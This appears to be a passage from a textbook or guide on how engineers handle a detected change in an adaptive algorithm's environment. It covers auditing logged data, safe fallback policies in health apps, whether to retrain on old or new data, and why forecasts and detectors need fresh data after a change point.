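Engineers should check the data first. If 30% of the prompts recorded as sent never reach a phone, a true benefit of ten seconds looks like seven, which could easily be mistaken for habituation. While engineers compare the algorithm's records with what users received, they should keep the suspect data but stop the algorithm from learning from it.

Meanwhile, the system needs a policy that is safe under the new conditions. Sending prompts at random is a reasonable fallback for toothbrushing but would be dangerous for insulin. The old baseline may have deteriorated too, so the team should check it against recent data before returning to it. If a patient has unexpected low glucose readings, a clinician should review the dose at once, without waiting for a statistical explanation.

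If the data are sound, the team can check inputs, rewards and transitions separately to find what changed. A new mix of visitors may not require a new policy. If clicks fell for only one item, a small randomized comparison can show whether a different item is now better, and it also produces the data for relearning.

The team then has to decide how much of the old log to keep. In the Intern Health Study, restarting helped in emergency medicine and hurt in paediatrics, which is evidence against a fixed rule. Engineers can train one policy on all the data and another on only the data since the change, then compare them on recent episodes held out from both. If the detected change could plausibly be a false alarm, giving the old data less weight is a compromise between keeping and deleting them.

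Any forecast fitted across the change point is no longer valid, and neither is an approval that relied on it. Fitting a new trend requires enough episodes from after the change. Until those are collected, the forecast interval will be wide, so most candidate policies should fail the safety test. The detector also restarts with no data. To detect a sudden 40-point fall, it needs 80 showings of B before the fall and 80 after. At 20 showings a month, collecting them would take about eight months, so the absence of an alarm in the first few months would be almost no evidence about whether B had changed.
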